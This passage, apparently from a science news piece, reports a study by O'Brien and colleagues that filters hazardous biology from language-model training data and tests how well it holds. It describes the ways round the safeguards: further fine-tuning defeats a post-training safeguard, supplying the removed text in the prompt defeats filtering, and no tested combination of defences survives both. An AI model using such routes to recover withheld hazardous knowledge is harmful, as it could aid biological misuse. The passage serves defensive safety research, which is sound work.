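The researchers found no loss of general ability in tests of practical common sense, understanding of short passages and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that did not show the answer options. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, about two and a half times the size of the library. By contrast, a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

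Filtering did not stop the models from using the removed knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding the other safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given relevant text.

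The researchers used modest models and trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half the questions on a standard test of hazardous biology. A leading model might lose more from the same filter, because it could have learned more legitimate medicine and biology from the removed text. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from related science.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using the removed material if it is given that material after training. This weakness can also be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. If one of the 1,000 books were an advanced virology handbook, the developer could leave it out of training and still let an approved researcher consult it through the model.
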